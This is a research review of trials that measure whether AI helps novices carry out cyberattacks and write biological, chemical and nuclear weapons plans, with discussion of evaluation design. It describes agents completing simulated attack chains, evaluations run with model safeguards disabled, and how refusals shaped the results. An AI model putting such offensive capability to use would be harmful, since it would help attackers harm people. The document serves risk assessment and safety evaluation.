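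The distinction affects how far the results apply to criminals. A volunteer can lose interest with few consequences, but a person who expects to make money from an attack already has a reason to persist. Extra motivation from AI would help that person less, though new skills would still help. However, some people may never become attackers because the first steps are so discouraging, and a little early success could change that. With this possibility in mind, RAND urges AI companies to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and advises security teams to prepare for more persistent ones.

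Records of how participants spent their eight hours could help separate the explanations. People without AI who stopped early while still making progress probably lacked motivation, while those who used all their time and got nowhere probably lacked skill. A test without AI afterward, like the one Wiles and colleagues gave consultants, would show whether participants had learned anything.

### Refusals during the trial

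Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them at some point. Of those, 40%, or about one in five of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured both what the models could do and how strictly companies had restricted them. Participants in the biology trial used models without the usual filters, so the low finishing rates in the two trials are not quite comparable.

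The trial left the models' safeguards on, which makes sense for a study of what novices can do with the products companies offer. But the result probably understates how much the same models could help someone whose requests were not refused. Comparing participants who were refused with those who were not would not correct for this, because people who ask more questions or get further have more chances to be refused.

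Refusals could have produced some of the onboarding pattern. Requests at the start of an exercise can look like ordinary study, while later ones look more like an attack. If the models refused the later requests more often, AI would help most at the start even if it was equally capable throughout. Counting refusals by stage would test this, and adding a third group that used the same models without safeguards would show how much refusals affected the results overall.

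Safeguards can also change during a study. One researcher preparing a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that the same public model had started to refuse more requests after an update. RAND's trial lasted long enough that this could have happened, so people who took part in January may have used a stricter model than those who took part in September.

Protection that depends on refusals may also be temporary. Companies have less control over models that anyone can download. These models were six to ten months behind the leading ones in AISI's 2025 cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed.

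### An agent attempts the same exercises

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the trial's exercises to an Anthropic agent running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each exercise in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge. They provided little supervision beyond dealing with frozen processes.

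This is far larger than any change the trial measured, but it does not show the effect of agents alone. The models were newer, the AI acted instead of advising, and researchers who knew the exercises replaced the participants. The study also had no control group.

Whether novices would get the same result matters more for judging the danger than why the results improved. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without any cybersecurity expertise can now solve these exercises if they can install the agent. This is plausible because the instructions required no expertise. The researchers acknowledge that installing and running the agent may still intimidate some people, but they expect this obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because chatbots can help.

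One model used progress that a different model had already made on a practice system, which saved it time and money. This complicates the comparison with the human participants, because any run that began this way was easier than theirs. Outside a test, the same behavior could help an attacker get back into a system whose owners had only partly repaired it.

### What remains for the novice to do

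A person working with a chatbot has to complete every stage themselves, even if the chatbot explains how. A person using an agent has to get it running, tell it what to do and recognize whether it has succeeded, but the stages in between depend mostly on the agent. Novices and experts could finish exercises like RAND's at similar rates, because both would be giving the same job to the same agent.

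Finishing rates may also change more suddenly when everyone relies on the same agent. Nearly all of them may fail until the agent can pass the hardest stage, and then nearly all may succeed. When people do the work themselves, a slightly better model gets only a few more of them to the end. Almost no people finished the harder chains, but within a few months agents had solved all of them.

Agents can also get far without finishing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's second study, completed an average of 16 steps and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts.

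If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore double how often an agent finishes. AISI reported in May 2026 that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six times in ten. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports that agents got further when they had more computing power, with no sign of a plateau, so extra computing power can make up for some of a model's weaknesses.

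The nearest evidence on beginners comes from picoCTF, an online hacking competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, report that between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in each of 2021, 2023 and 2024, and that nearly half did in 2026. The share who solved three or more rose from 6% in 2021 to almost a quarter in 2026.

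Kearns and colleagues could not tell who had used AI, but they argue persuasively that easier challenges, leaked answers or more talented entrants would not explain the whole pattern. Some first-time entrants may have learned their skills elsewhere. More newcomers solved hard problems, but because each challenge stood alone, the figures don't measure whether more of them could finish a long chain of steps.

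Some participants also failed in a new way. Their agents found made-up answers on outside websites, and the participants submitted them without checking. Some later contacted the organizers to contest their disqualification or to ask them to get the false answers taken down. Kearns and colleagues stress that this evidence is preliminary and comes from a small share of the competitors. Still, it shows why people who do not understand an agent's work can struggle to tell whether it has succeeded.

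That obstacle does not stop everyone. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that an unskilled person used agents to break into 14 companies but left serious gaps in the work. We cannot infer from one case how many others tried and failed.

### Exercises with nobody defending

Nobody was defending the practice systems in RAND's exercises. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests without defenders may soon be too easy to measure progress, and that researchers need to add active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. AISI likewise noted that models in the 32-step simulation faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. A researcher working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that if the tasks are unrealistic, "then who cares about the uplift".

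When defenders are present, a failed attempt can end the attack. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing a stage on each attempt. With ten attempts and no defender, it passes 89% of the time. If each failure carries a 30% chance that a defender notices and shuts the agent out, it passes only about 45% of the time. Its chance of finishing three such stages falls from 71% to 9%. Defenders might also restore some of the gap between novices and experts, because an agent's user could face decisions that never arise in passive exercises.

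Tests that include defenders cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. AI may also make defenders better, an effect that tests of attackers alone don't measure.

In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security controls than the 32-step network and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public might not get the same results. RAND's participants had much older models with safeguards on, so their low finishing rates are a poor guide to what a novice could do today with an agent without safeguards.

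## How AI developers grade written plans in weapons-risk trials

AI companies cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so when they test people before releasing a model, they usually ask for a written plan and have experts grade it. In Anthropic's biological trials of this kind, participants with AI wrote better plans than those with only the internet, but graders found serious errors in every plan.

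### The trials of 2024

The first trials found no significant uplift. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, in its review of earlier studies, gives a P value of 0.64 for the difference in the plans' viability, so chance could easily explain it. OpenAI compared people using GPT-4 and the web with people using only the web. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the GPT-4 group averaged 0.88 points higher among the 50 experts and 0.25 points higher among the 50 students. These gains were not significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Anthropic also found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a trial with 30 people.

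These results are weak evidence that the models were useless. Even if RAND had split its 15 teams as evenly as possible, the trial would reliably have detected only an effect large enough to put the average plan with AI ahead of more than nine in ten plans without it. The models RAND tested also dated from the summer of 2023. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the company's newer trials are an important update to RAND's result because models had improved so much since then.

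### Higher scores in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. It omits OpenAI's 2024 trial, so it probably covers only the companies' more recent models.

Anthropic describes its trial in the *system card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a company's published account of a model's abilities and risks. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic calls the participants novices but doesn't say how little experience a person must have to count as one. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

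On average, the control group scored 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated that scores were 1.70 times as high as the control group's with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times as high with Opus 4.

Anthropic considered average scores up to 2.8 times the control group's acceptable and expected significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out danger and released the model with stricter protections. That caution was sensible, because the 63% average with Opus 4 would have exceeded the limit if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. In a control group of ten, grading one plan 30 points lower would have made that difference.

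No model could have reached the upper threshold of five times in this trial, because a perfect score of 100% is only four times the 25% that people averaged without AI. A ratio of average scores depends heavily on how many points people can earn without AI, so a rubric with many easy points makes even a very helpful model's effect look small.

Every participant's plan also contained *critical failures*, errors serious enough to make the plan fail. If success means a plan with no critical failures, the success rate was zero in every group, even though Opus 4 had more than doubled the score.

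### Why a better plan can still fail

An average score lets good work in one part of a plan offset bad work in another, which doesn't happen in a real project. For example, a plan that earns 86 of 96 points but contains a fatal error scores higher than one that earns 58 points and contains none, even though only the second could work.

Counting fatal errors avoids this problem, as does AISI's protocol scale. Anthropic counted them in a trial reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in weapons, so the trial did not test novices. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. The rubric had 96 points and 18 critical-failure "gates", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

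If people are equally likely to fail at each gate, and failing at one gate has no bearing on the others, an average of *m* failures gives

Share of protocols with no critical failure = (1 − *m*/18)¹⁸

The last column of the table applies this formula. It is an illustration, and the other figures come from the system card.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures | Share with none, by the formula |
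|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result | – | 1.8 | 15% |

Mythos Preview had about a third fewer fatal errors than Opus 4.6, a real improvement in the documents. By the formula, though, almost none of the protocols would work with either model. Another improvement of similar size, from 4.3 fatal errors to 1.8, would raise the share of working protocols to about one in seven. A trial that reports only working protocols could therefore show no change for several generations of models and then a rapid one, while a count of fatal errors would show the progress in between.

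No participant wrote a complete protocol. Even the best attempt written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, slightly worse than the average Anthropic had set as its benchmark. But zero successes among 12 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%, so the trial does not show that success would be rare in a larger group.

The formula could predict too few working protocols if a few careful people avoid most errors, or too many if nearly everyone fails at the same gates. At least ten of the 12 protocols written with Mythos Preview had four or more failures, which is slight evidence for the second case. Anthropic does not report which gates people failed. If they were mostly the same ones, a model that learned to avoid those few errors could make many protocols work at once.

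Small differences between the groups mean little. People with Opus 4.6 made more fatal errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, but this is weak evidence that the model got worse, because the groups contained different people and those with Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the newer trial's control group, which had only six members.

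The measure also affects how dangerous a model appears. On two automated virology tasks, Mythos Preview working alone scored 0.81 and 0.94, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In the trial with biologists, it remained far from the benchmark. The tasks differed, but someone who saw only the automated scores could easily have concluded that the model's plans were nearly ready to use.

Anthropic did not treat the missed benchmark as proof of safety and kept the protections it uses for models that might help people make known weapons. It also withheld Mythos Preview from general release, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities.

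### Different people and different measures in later trials

In another trial of Mythos Preview, ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic scenario. Even one plan would have counted as a notable result if graders had found it both credible and substantially improved by the model. No plan met this standard, which is reasonable for rare disasters because the best plan matters more than the average one. Graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, so a plan could become more detailed without becoming workable.

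In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each made up of a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic mentions no control group for this trial, so the uplift is the teams' own impression. A chemistry trial compared seven chemists using the model with three using only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift in that trial, but three people are too few to show what chemists can do without AI.

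Anthropic was most worried by the result of a harmless task, in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outscored all three teams with plant disease specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could replace specialist knowledge on some tasks, but general biologists would take the top two places one time in five by chance if the two kinds of team were equally good. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. AI may well have narrowed the gap between general biologists and specialists, but every team had AI, so neither exercise shows how large the gap would have been without it.

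Anthropic also changed what it was testing for. In April 2026, its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable group. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this described many existing models. By June, a model had to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which is harder. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell just short, but still restricted access to advanced biology in the public version. It based the decision on several trials, expert opinions and automated tests, not on any single score.

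AI developers do not run human trials for every release. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 groups its biological results under two headings, both for automated tests. In the later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may skip demanding studies such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier.

Experts developed scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and then rated them. The biologists' median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. There was no control group for these ratings, and the experts were judging their own work. Anthropic's science fellows, who took part for the first time, produced plans that were only marginally feasible. The card gives no count of critical failures, so it is unclear whether the average number has fallen since Mythos Preview.

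People who knew how to challenge the model reportedly caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Novices would often be in the second group. PhD-level biologists may therefore make fewer fatal errors than novices using the same model, although novices could still gain more from AI because they start with less knowledge.

### Amazon's threshold for material uplift

Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the largest trial of written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports 527 usable participants, although its group sizes add up to 531. The trial tested an unreleased model in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Most participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. The nuclear domain had no minimum coursework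 requirement.

The researchers divided people in each domain into three groups. One group planned with AI from the start, and another worked without AI throughout. The third planned for six hours without AI, then returned for four hours to revise the plan with it. This let the researchers measure how much AI helped people write a new plan separately from how much it helped them improve an existing one.

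At least two technical experts and two operations experts graded each plan. They did not know who had used AI, and staff removed phrases that would have revealed it. The graders scored each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so these scores resemble the stage success rate. They then estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

An improvement counted as *material uplift* if, on at least one score, it was statistically significant after correction for the number of scores and was at least 10% of the scale (one point on a 0-to-10 scale, for example). Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. This rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it can easily miss a real effect, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

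No group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from four more hours of work. This flaw alone could not trigger the threshold, because new plans also had to be better with AI.

The researchers also tested reliability by checking the experts' estimates of whether a plan would deliver the weapon or material against the success rate of known historical attempts.

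| Domain | Instruction rated expert level | Estimated reliability with AI | Historical threshold | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

Expert-level instruction was almost equally common in the chemical and radiological domains, but only the radiological domain met the standard for material uplift. Evidently, good answers from the model did not always lead to much better plans than people could write without it.

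The reliability test is hard to interpret. Its thresholds are lowest where past attempts failed most often, and the radiological threshold is based on three successes in 42 known plots. The 23% that passed the radiological threshold would have failed the chemical one. The test also has no control group, so plans written without AI might have passed too. The finding of material uplift is better supported because it came from comparing plans written with and without AI.

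The lack of material uplift in biology does not contradict Anthropic's 2025 result, because Anthropic's participants had up to two days instead of six hours, used a different model and were graded on a different rubric. In response to the results, Amazon added safety training aimed at the weaknesses found in the trial and updated its content filter. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon retested it.

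### The case for grading plans, and the case against

Grading plans is safe because nobody handles dangerous material. It can also cover stages of a weapons project that no laboratory study could ethically include, and companies can test a model without its safeguards before public release. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models now approach perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biology tests. The plans in these trials still contain enough errors to distinguish better models from worse ones.

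Speed is the other main advantage. A plan-writing trial can take a few days, while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took more than a year. Amazon could change its model and test it again before a wider release, which would be difficult with a trial that long.

In principle, a company can also repeat the same trial for each new model and follow the trend. Anthropic's trials do not yet provide such a trend because the participants, tasks, time limits and measures have changed. Large trials are also hard to repeat. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to find its participants, then needed several experts to grade every plan. AI graders would be cheaper, but AISI's experience suggests they can be too generous.

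The main objection to grading written plans is that nobody builds what they describe, so a grader can only predict whether a plan would work and may overrate or underrate it. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check whether the biological designs in its Mythos 5 tests would work.

A plan that passes grading can still fail in practice. In the recount of the laboratory trial's cloning task, more than half of the people who had chosen correctly failed at the manual work, and grading their plans would not have revealed this. Anthropic likewise warns that its virology procedure would be difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol.

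Someone carrying out a flawed plan may notice an error, ask the AI system about it and try again, whereas participants in these trials never find out what went wrong. Some fatal errors show up on the first day and take an hour to correct, while others stay hidden until the end and waste months of work. Counting critical failures gives both kinds equal weight, so it can make a project look harder than it would be for someone patient enough to keep revising the plan.

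## Where the work stops, compared across the cases

AI clearly helped novices with early stages or separate pieces of a project in most of the cases where researchers measured this. No large trial has shown that it made novices more likely to finish a project. The table compares the main cases. "Early" means first stages and separate pieces of work, and "end" means whatever the researchers counted as finished.

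| Case | Who took part | What counted as finished | Uplift early on | Uplift at the end | Where people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App contest (Chen and colleagues) | 184 teams, about two years of programming on average | A valid web app | Not measured | Not measured; 22% of teams submitted one | Before submitting anything |
| Data science (Wiles and colleagues) | Consultants, mostly without coding experience | Single tasks only | 17 to 49 percentage points | Not measured | Largest gap to specialists in prediction |
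| Biology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 novices | Correct answers | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17% | Not measured | No later stage |
| Virology protocols (AISI) | Non-experts | A feasible written protocol | 4.7 times the odds | Not measured | No later stage |
| Weapons plans (Anthropic, 2025) | Groups of 8 to 10 novices | A plan without critical failures | Scores 1.7 to 2.5 times as high | None; no plan qualified | Critical failures in every plan |
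| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | 153 people with at most two weeks of laboratory experience | Three core tasks | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps | None visible: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Cloning and virus production |
| Laboratory pilot (Los Alamos) | 10 employees without laboratory experience | A confirmed product | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 on the first attempt | 3 of 5 against 2 of 5 | Too few people to say |
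| Hacking trial (Aguirre and colleagues) | 157 people, sorted by skill | Every stage of an attack chain | Largest on the first questions | 18 points for novices on the easiest chain, but uncertain; almost no finishers on the harder ones | Later stages of the harder chains |

Much of the "end" column is empty because few researchers followed people that far. Where they did, so few people finished that the results are hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. From the internet group's finishing rate of 6.6%, those would be increases to about 12% and 17%.

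Still, most people in the two large trials did not finish, with or without AI. Researchers have suggested several reasons, five of which can be compared across the cases.

### Novices cannot tell wrong advice from right

This explanation fits the widest range of cases. In the laboratory trial, about half of the AI users who attempted cloning used the wrong components or method, and Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent wrong advice in their transcripts. App builders overlook wrong prices and exposed data, and some newcomers to a hacking competition submitted false answers that their agents had picked up. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can judge a suggestion before acting on it, which may be why trained researchers have done well with AI in other studies.

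Experts put effort into following up on AI answers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the answers to about a third of their requests, for example to have them checked or revised. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise, which is also when a novice is least equipped to judge the answer.

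However, novices also do worse when they reject good advice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. And people without AI failed at cloning about as often as people with it, so bad AI advice can't be the only reason they fail. Novices probably have trouble judging any source, including websites and their own reasoning. More accurate models would then help them even if their judgment stayed the same.

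### They lack hands-on skill

More than half of the people who chose correctly in the cloning task still failed at the manual work. Some people had trouble with much simpler skills. The trial's opening test involved measuring small volumes of liquid, and so few people passed it that the researchers relaxed the requirement for moving on after the first day. About a fifth of participants, including some who left early, never passed the full test.

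AI may have helped with this skill too, although it gave advice mainly in words. People with AI typically needed five attempts to pass the measuring test, compared with eight for people without it.

A lack of manual skill cannot explain why novices stall in the other cases, because hacking exercises and apps require none. More than half of the internet group also learned cell culture despite lacking it. Lack of manual skill is a major obstacle in the laboratory, but novices would still have trouble finishing projects even if they had that skill.

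### They do not get the best out of the model

On most of the biology question sets, the best model alone scored higher than novices using AI. In the hacking exercises, Sperisen and colleagues' agent later succeeded where people with chatbots had failed, though it also ran on newer models.

Experienced AI users showed no clear advantage in the laboratory trial, although they should have if poor use of AI were the main problem. Among people with AI, each standard deviation of additional experience with it was associated with 0.78 times the odds of success at cell culture (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.31). Heavier use during the trial had no clear effect either. A moderate benefit from skilled use remains possible, because both intervals are wide, people reported their own experience, and everyone had taken the same four-hour course.

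It is also hard to separate the user's limitations from the model's, since a better model can make sense of the same vague prompt.

### They run out of time or persistence

Giving up explains little of the low finishing rate in the laboratory trial. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. All nine finishers were among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, so only 7% of them finished. The researchers paid participants by the hour, though, so attendance doesn't prove that everyone kept trying hard. Of the 77 people with AI, 17 never requested materials for cloning.

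Time is a better explanation, at least for virus production. People could attempt it only after succeeding at cell culture. Half of the AI group had done so by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45, in a trial that lasted about eight weeks. The slower half of the internet group therefore had little more than a week left for virus production, if they got to it at all. This may partly explain why 14 people with AI succeeded at it, compared with nine without.

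Participants did not seem to feel very rushed. In a workload questionnaire, both groups rated the work's mental demands higher than its time pressure in both the first and last weeks. More time might have helped some of them, but people with the wrong components would still have needed a way to find that out.

In the hacking trial, participants had eight hours, and the published results don't show how many stopped early.

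### Parts that work separately fail together

A project can fail because one part fails, or because parts that work separately do not fit together. Software provides good evidence of the second problem. Coding tools made more mistakes as projects grew, and a new feature could break an old one.

The laboratory trial could not test for this, because participants never had to join their tasks into one workflow. It does show that people who succeeded at one hard task were more likely to succeed at the other. Across both groups, nine people succeeded at both cloning and virus production, compared with the four or so expected if success at the two had been unrelated. Even with this overlap, the finishing rate was low because each task was hard.

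Joining the tasks would probably have caused further failures. But working on a connected project can help, because someone may notice an earlier mistake when a later result is unexpected.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Biosecurity researchers disagree about how long a lack of know-how will stop novices from doing dangerous work, partly because the term "tacit knowledge" covers several things. Jia and colleagues list three kinds. *Weak* tacit knowledge is judgment that experts could write down but often don't. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skill. *Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to groups of people who have learned to work together.

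The strongest argument for a lasting barrier is that even experts can fail to reproduce each other's work, so a beginner with a chatbot would seem to have much worse prospects. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes a dispute over sapphire in the late twentieth century. Physicists in Moscow reported measuring a property of the crystal with a precision that others considered impossible, and laboratories in the United States and Britain could not match it. Those laboratories had professional staff, good equipment and a strong reason to succeed, because sapphire mirrors were being considered for gravitational-wave detectors.

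AI models may not fill this gap, because they learn largely from what people have recorded. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, points out that many small decisions and troubleshooting steps never make it into a paper's methods section. A person working alone also has no experienced colleagues to learn from. The case of Aum Shinrikyo offers some support. The Japanese cult had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon in the 1990s, though one group can fail for many reasons, including poor management.

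Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, arguing that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Video, which participants in the laboratory trial valued highly, is a plausible example.

Jia and colleagues reply that talk of one barrier combines skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognize common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions or diagnose undocumented failures can take years. They accept that such expert judgment is a real barrier for novices.

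They consider basic skills a weak barrier because training materials are easy to find, people become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate mistakes. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year. They also argue that causing harm does not always require expert judgment, so biosecurity professionals should not rely on inexperience to stop novices.

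The distinction between basic skills and expert judgment is sound, but the examples are weaker. Students usually have teachers and a working laboratory, and a degree takes years. The laboratory trial is a better test of learning on one's own. Its 39 sessions came to 156 hours, or about four working weeks. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture in that time, which fits the estimate of weeks, but fewer than one in five people succeeded at each of the harder tasks. The sapphire case has the opposite weakness, because a measurement that tests the limits of a field is weak evidence about routine techniques.

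The two sides therefore agree on more than the argument suggests. They disagree mainly about how much expert judgment a dangerous project would require. Public evidence does not settle this, and the experiment that would settle it would be unethical to run.

The other open question is whether AI can supply the judgment. Jia and colleagues leave AI's effect on these barriers for a later article. Rodriguez and colleagues think novices who get repeated feedback from AI could become "good enough" at laboratory work to pose a potential threat, but no published trial has tested this with the newest models. The effect of one-sentence hints in Reilly and colleagues' test suggests that models already contain some of the relevant knowledge but apply it unreliably. Weak tacit knowledge will probably be the first barrier to weaken because people can put it into words, while bodily skill will still take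 practice however good the model is.

### Scientists also get less help in the laboratory

Some of the difficulty may have nothing to do with inexperience. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week.

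The time savings did not remove the slow parts of respondents' work. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, toward stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Records also show that scientists concentrate their AI use on desk work. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages in Liao and colleagues' study. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. Scientists in Anthropic's survey considered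 generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis. These records show where people use AI, not necessarily where it helps most.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes two AI systems that did in hours the reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law explains why this may not speed up a whole project by much. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, then

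Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If desk work takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would go only twice as fast, because the laboratory half would take as long as before. This limit applies to experts and novices alike.

A scientist with a backlog still completes experiments but has more ideas than time to test them, whereas an unnoticed mistake can end a novice's project. The survey also doesn't show that AI was useless in the laboratory, because a bottleneck moves whenever earlier stages get faster. The scientists reported their own impressions, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users.

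Physical work is therefore slow for everyone, while the very low finishing rates are probably due much more to inexperience. None of the trials compared novices and experts on the same laboratory project with and without AI, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

### Fast feedback in software, slow feedback in the laboratory

The kind of work also affects how quickly people can recover from a mistake. Someone building an app can change it and run it again within seconds. In the laboratory trial, people who succeeded at cell culture typically needed three or four attempts, which took weeks.

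Quick feedback is only useful if the fault is visible, and a wrong price in an app often is not. Success is easier to recognize in hacking exercises, because a player who finds the hidden text knows the stage is complete. This probably made the exercises well suited to agents, which can keep trying until they succeed.

Checking is a burden for experts too. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and 45 minutes a week for someone who saves seven hours. Hall contrasts a mathematical proof, which people can check against formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which they have to test in a living system.

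Laboratories are also beginning to give agents physical work. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared specification that lets AI agents operate instruments such as microscopes and robotic arms. Anthropic says the specification cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, and that agents can sometimes recover from hardware errors on their own. The company is starting with a limited group of research laboratories and manufacturers and plans to develop safety tests with them.

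James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and mostly handle some kinds of chemistry experiment, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Most laboratory projects will therefore need people to carry out experiments for longer than software projects will need human programmers.

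## How studies can define and measure end-to-end success

To study whether AI helps novices finish a project, researchers must decide what counts as finishing, how many people to test, which people to test, and what to compare them with. Each choice can change the result. Several groups have published proposals for designing these studies better, and some of them conflict.

### Final results and steps along the way

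Counting only the people who finish misses a lot of progress. Hong and colleagues tracked small steps as well as milestones, because the milestones came so late that they barely distinguished people who had got far from people who had hardly begun. The researchers argue that people who reach later steps may finish with more time.

Early progress also does not always lead to finished work. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to its coding agent. After six months they had started 14% more data-based projects than a control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is short for a social science paper, so some of those projects may still produce one. To find out, researchers would have to follow participants for at least as long as such a project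 normally takes.

Even a final test can be only a proxy for success. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. If a product is meant for other people, some of them should help decide whether it is finished.

The Los Alamos paper *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* prefers description to formal tests and argues that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer. Amazon's trial of written plans is a counterexample, because the company changed its model after the results crossed a threshold.

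Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring the bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. Researchers first have to identify those tasks. In the laboratory trial, manual work looked like the main obstacle to cloning until Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used rather than what they had requested. Researchers should therefore code each step for both groups from records of the work itself, without knowing who had AI.

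Pass rates at a late stage are also hard to compare, because AI may have helped weaker participants get that far. Researchers can avoid this by starting all participants at that stage. More people then attempt it, but researchers can no longer see how earlier mistakes affect it.

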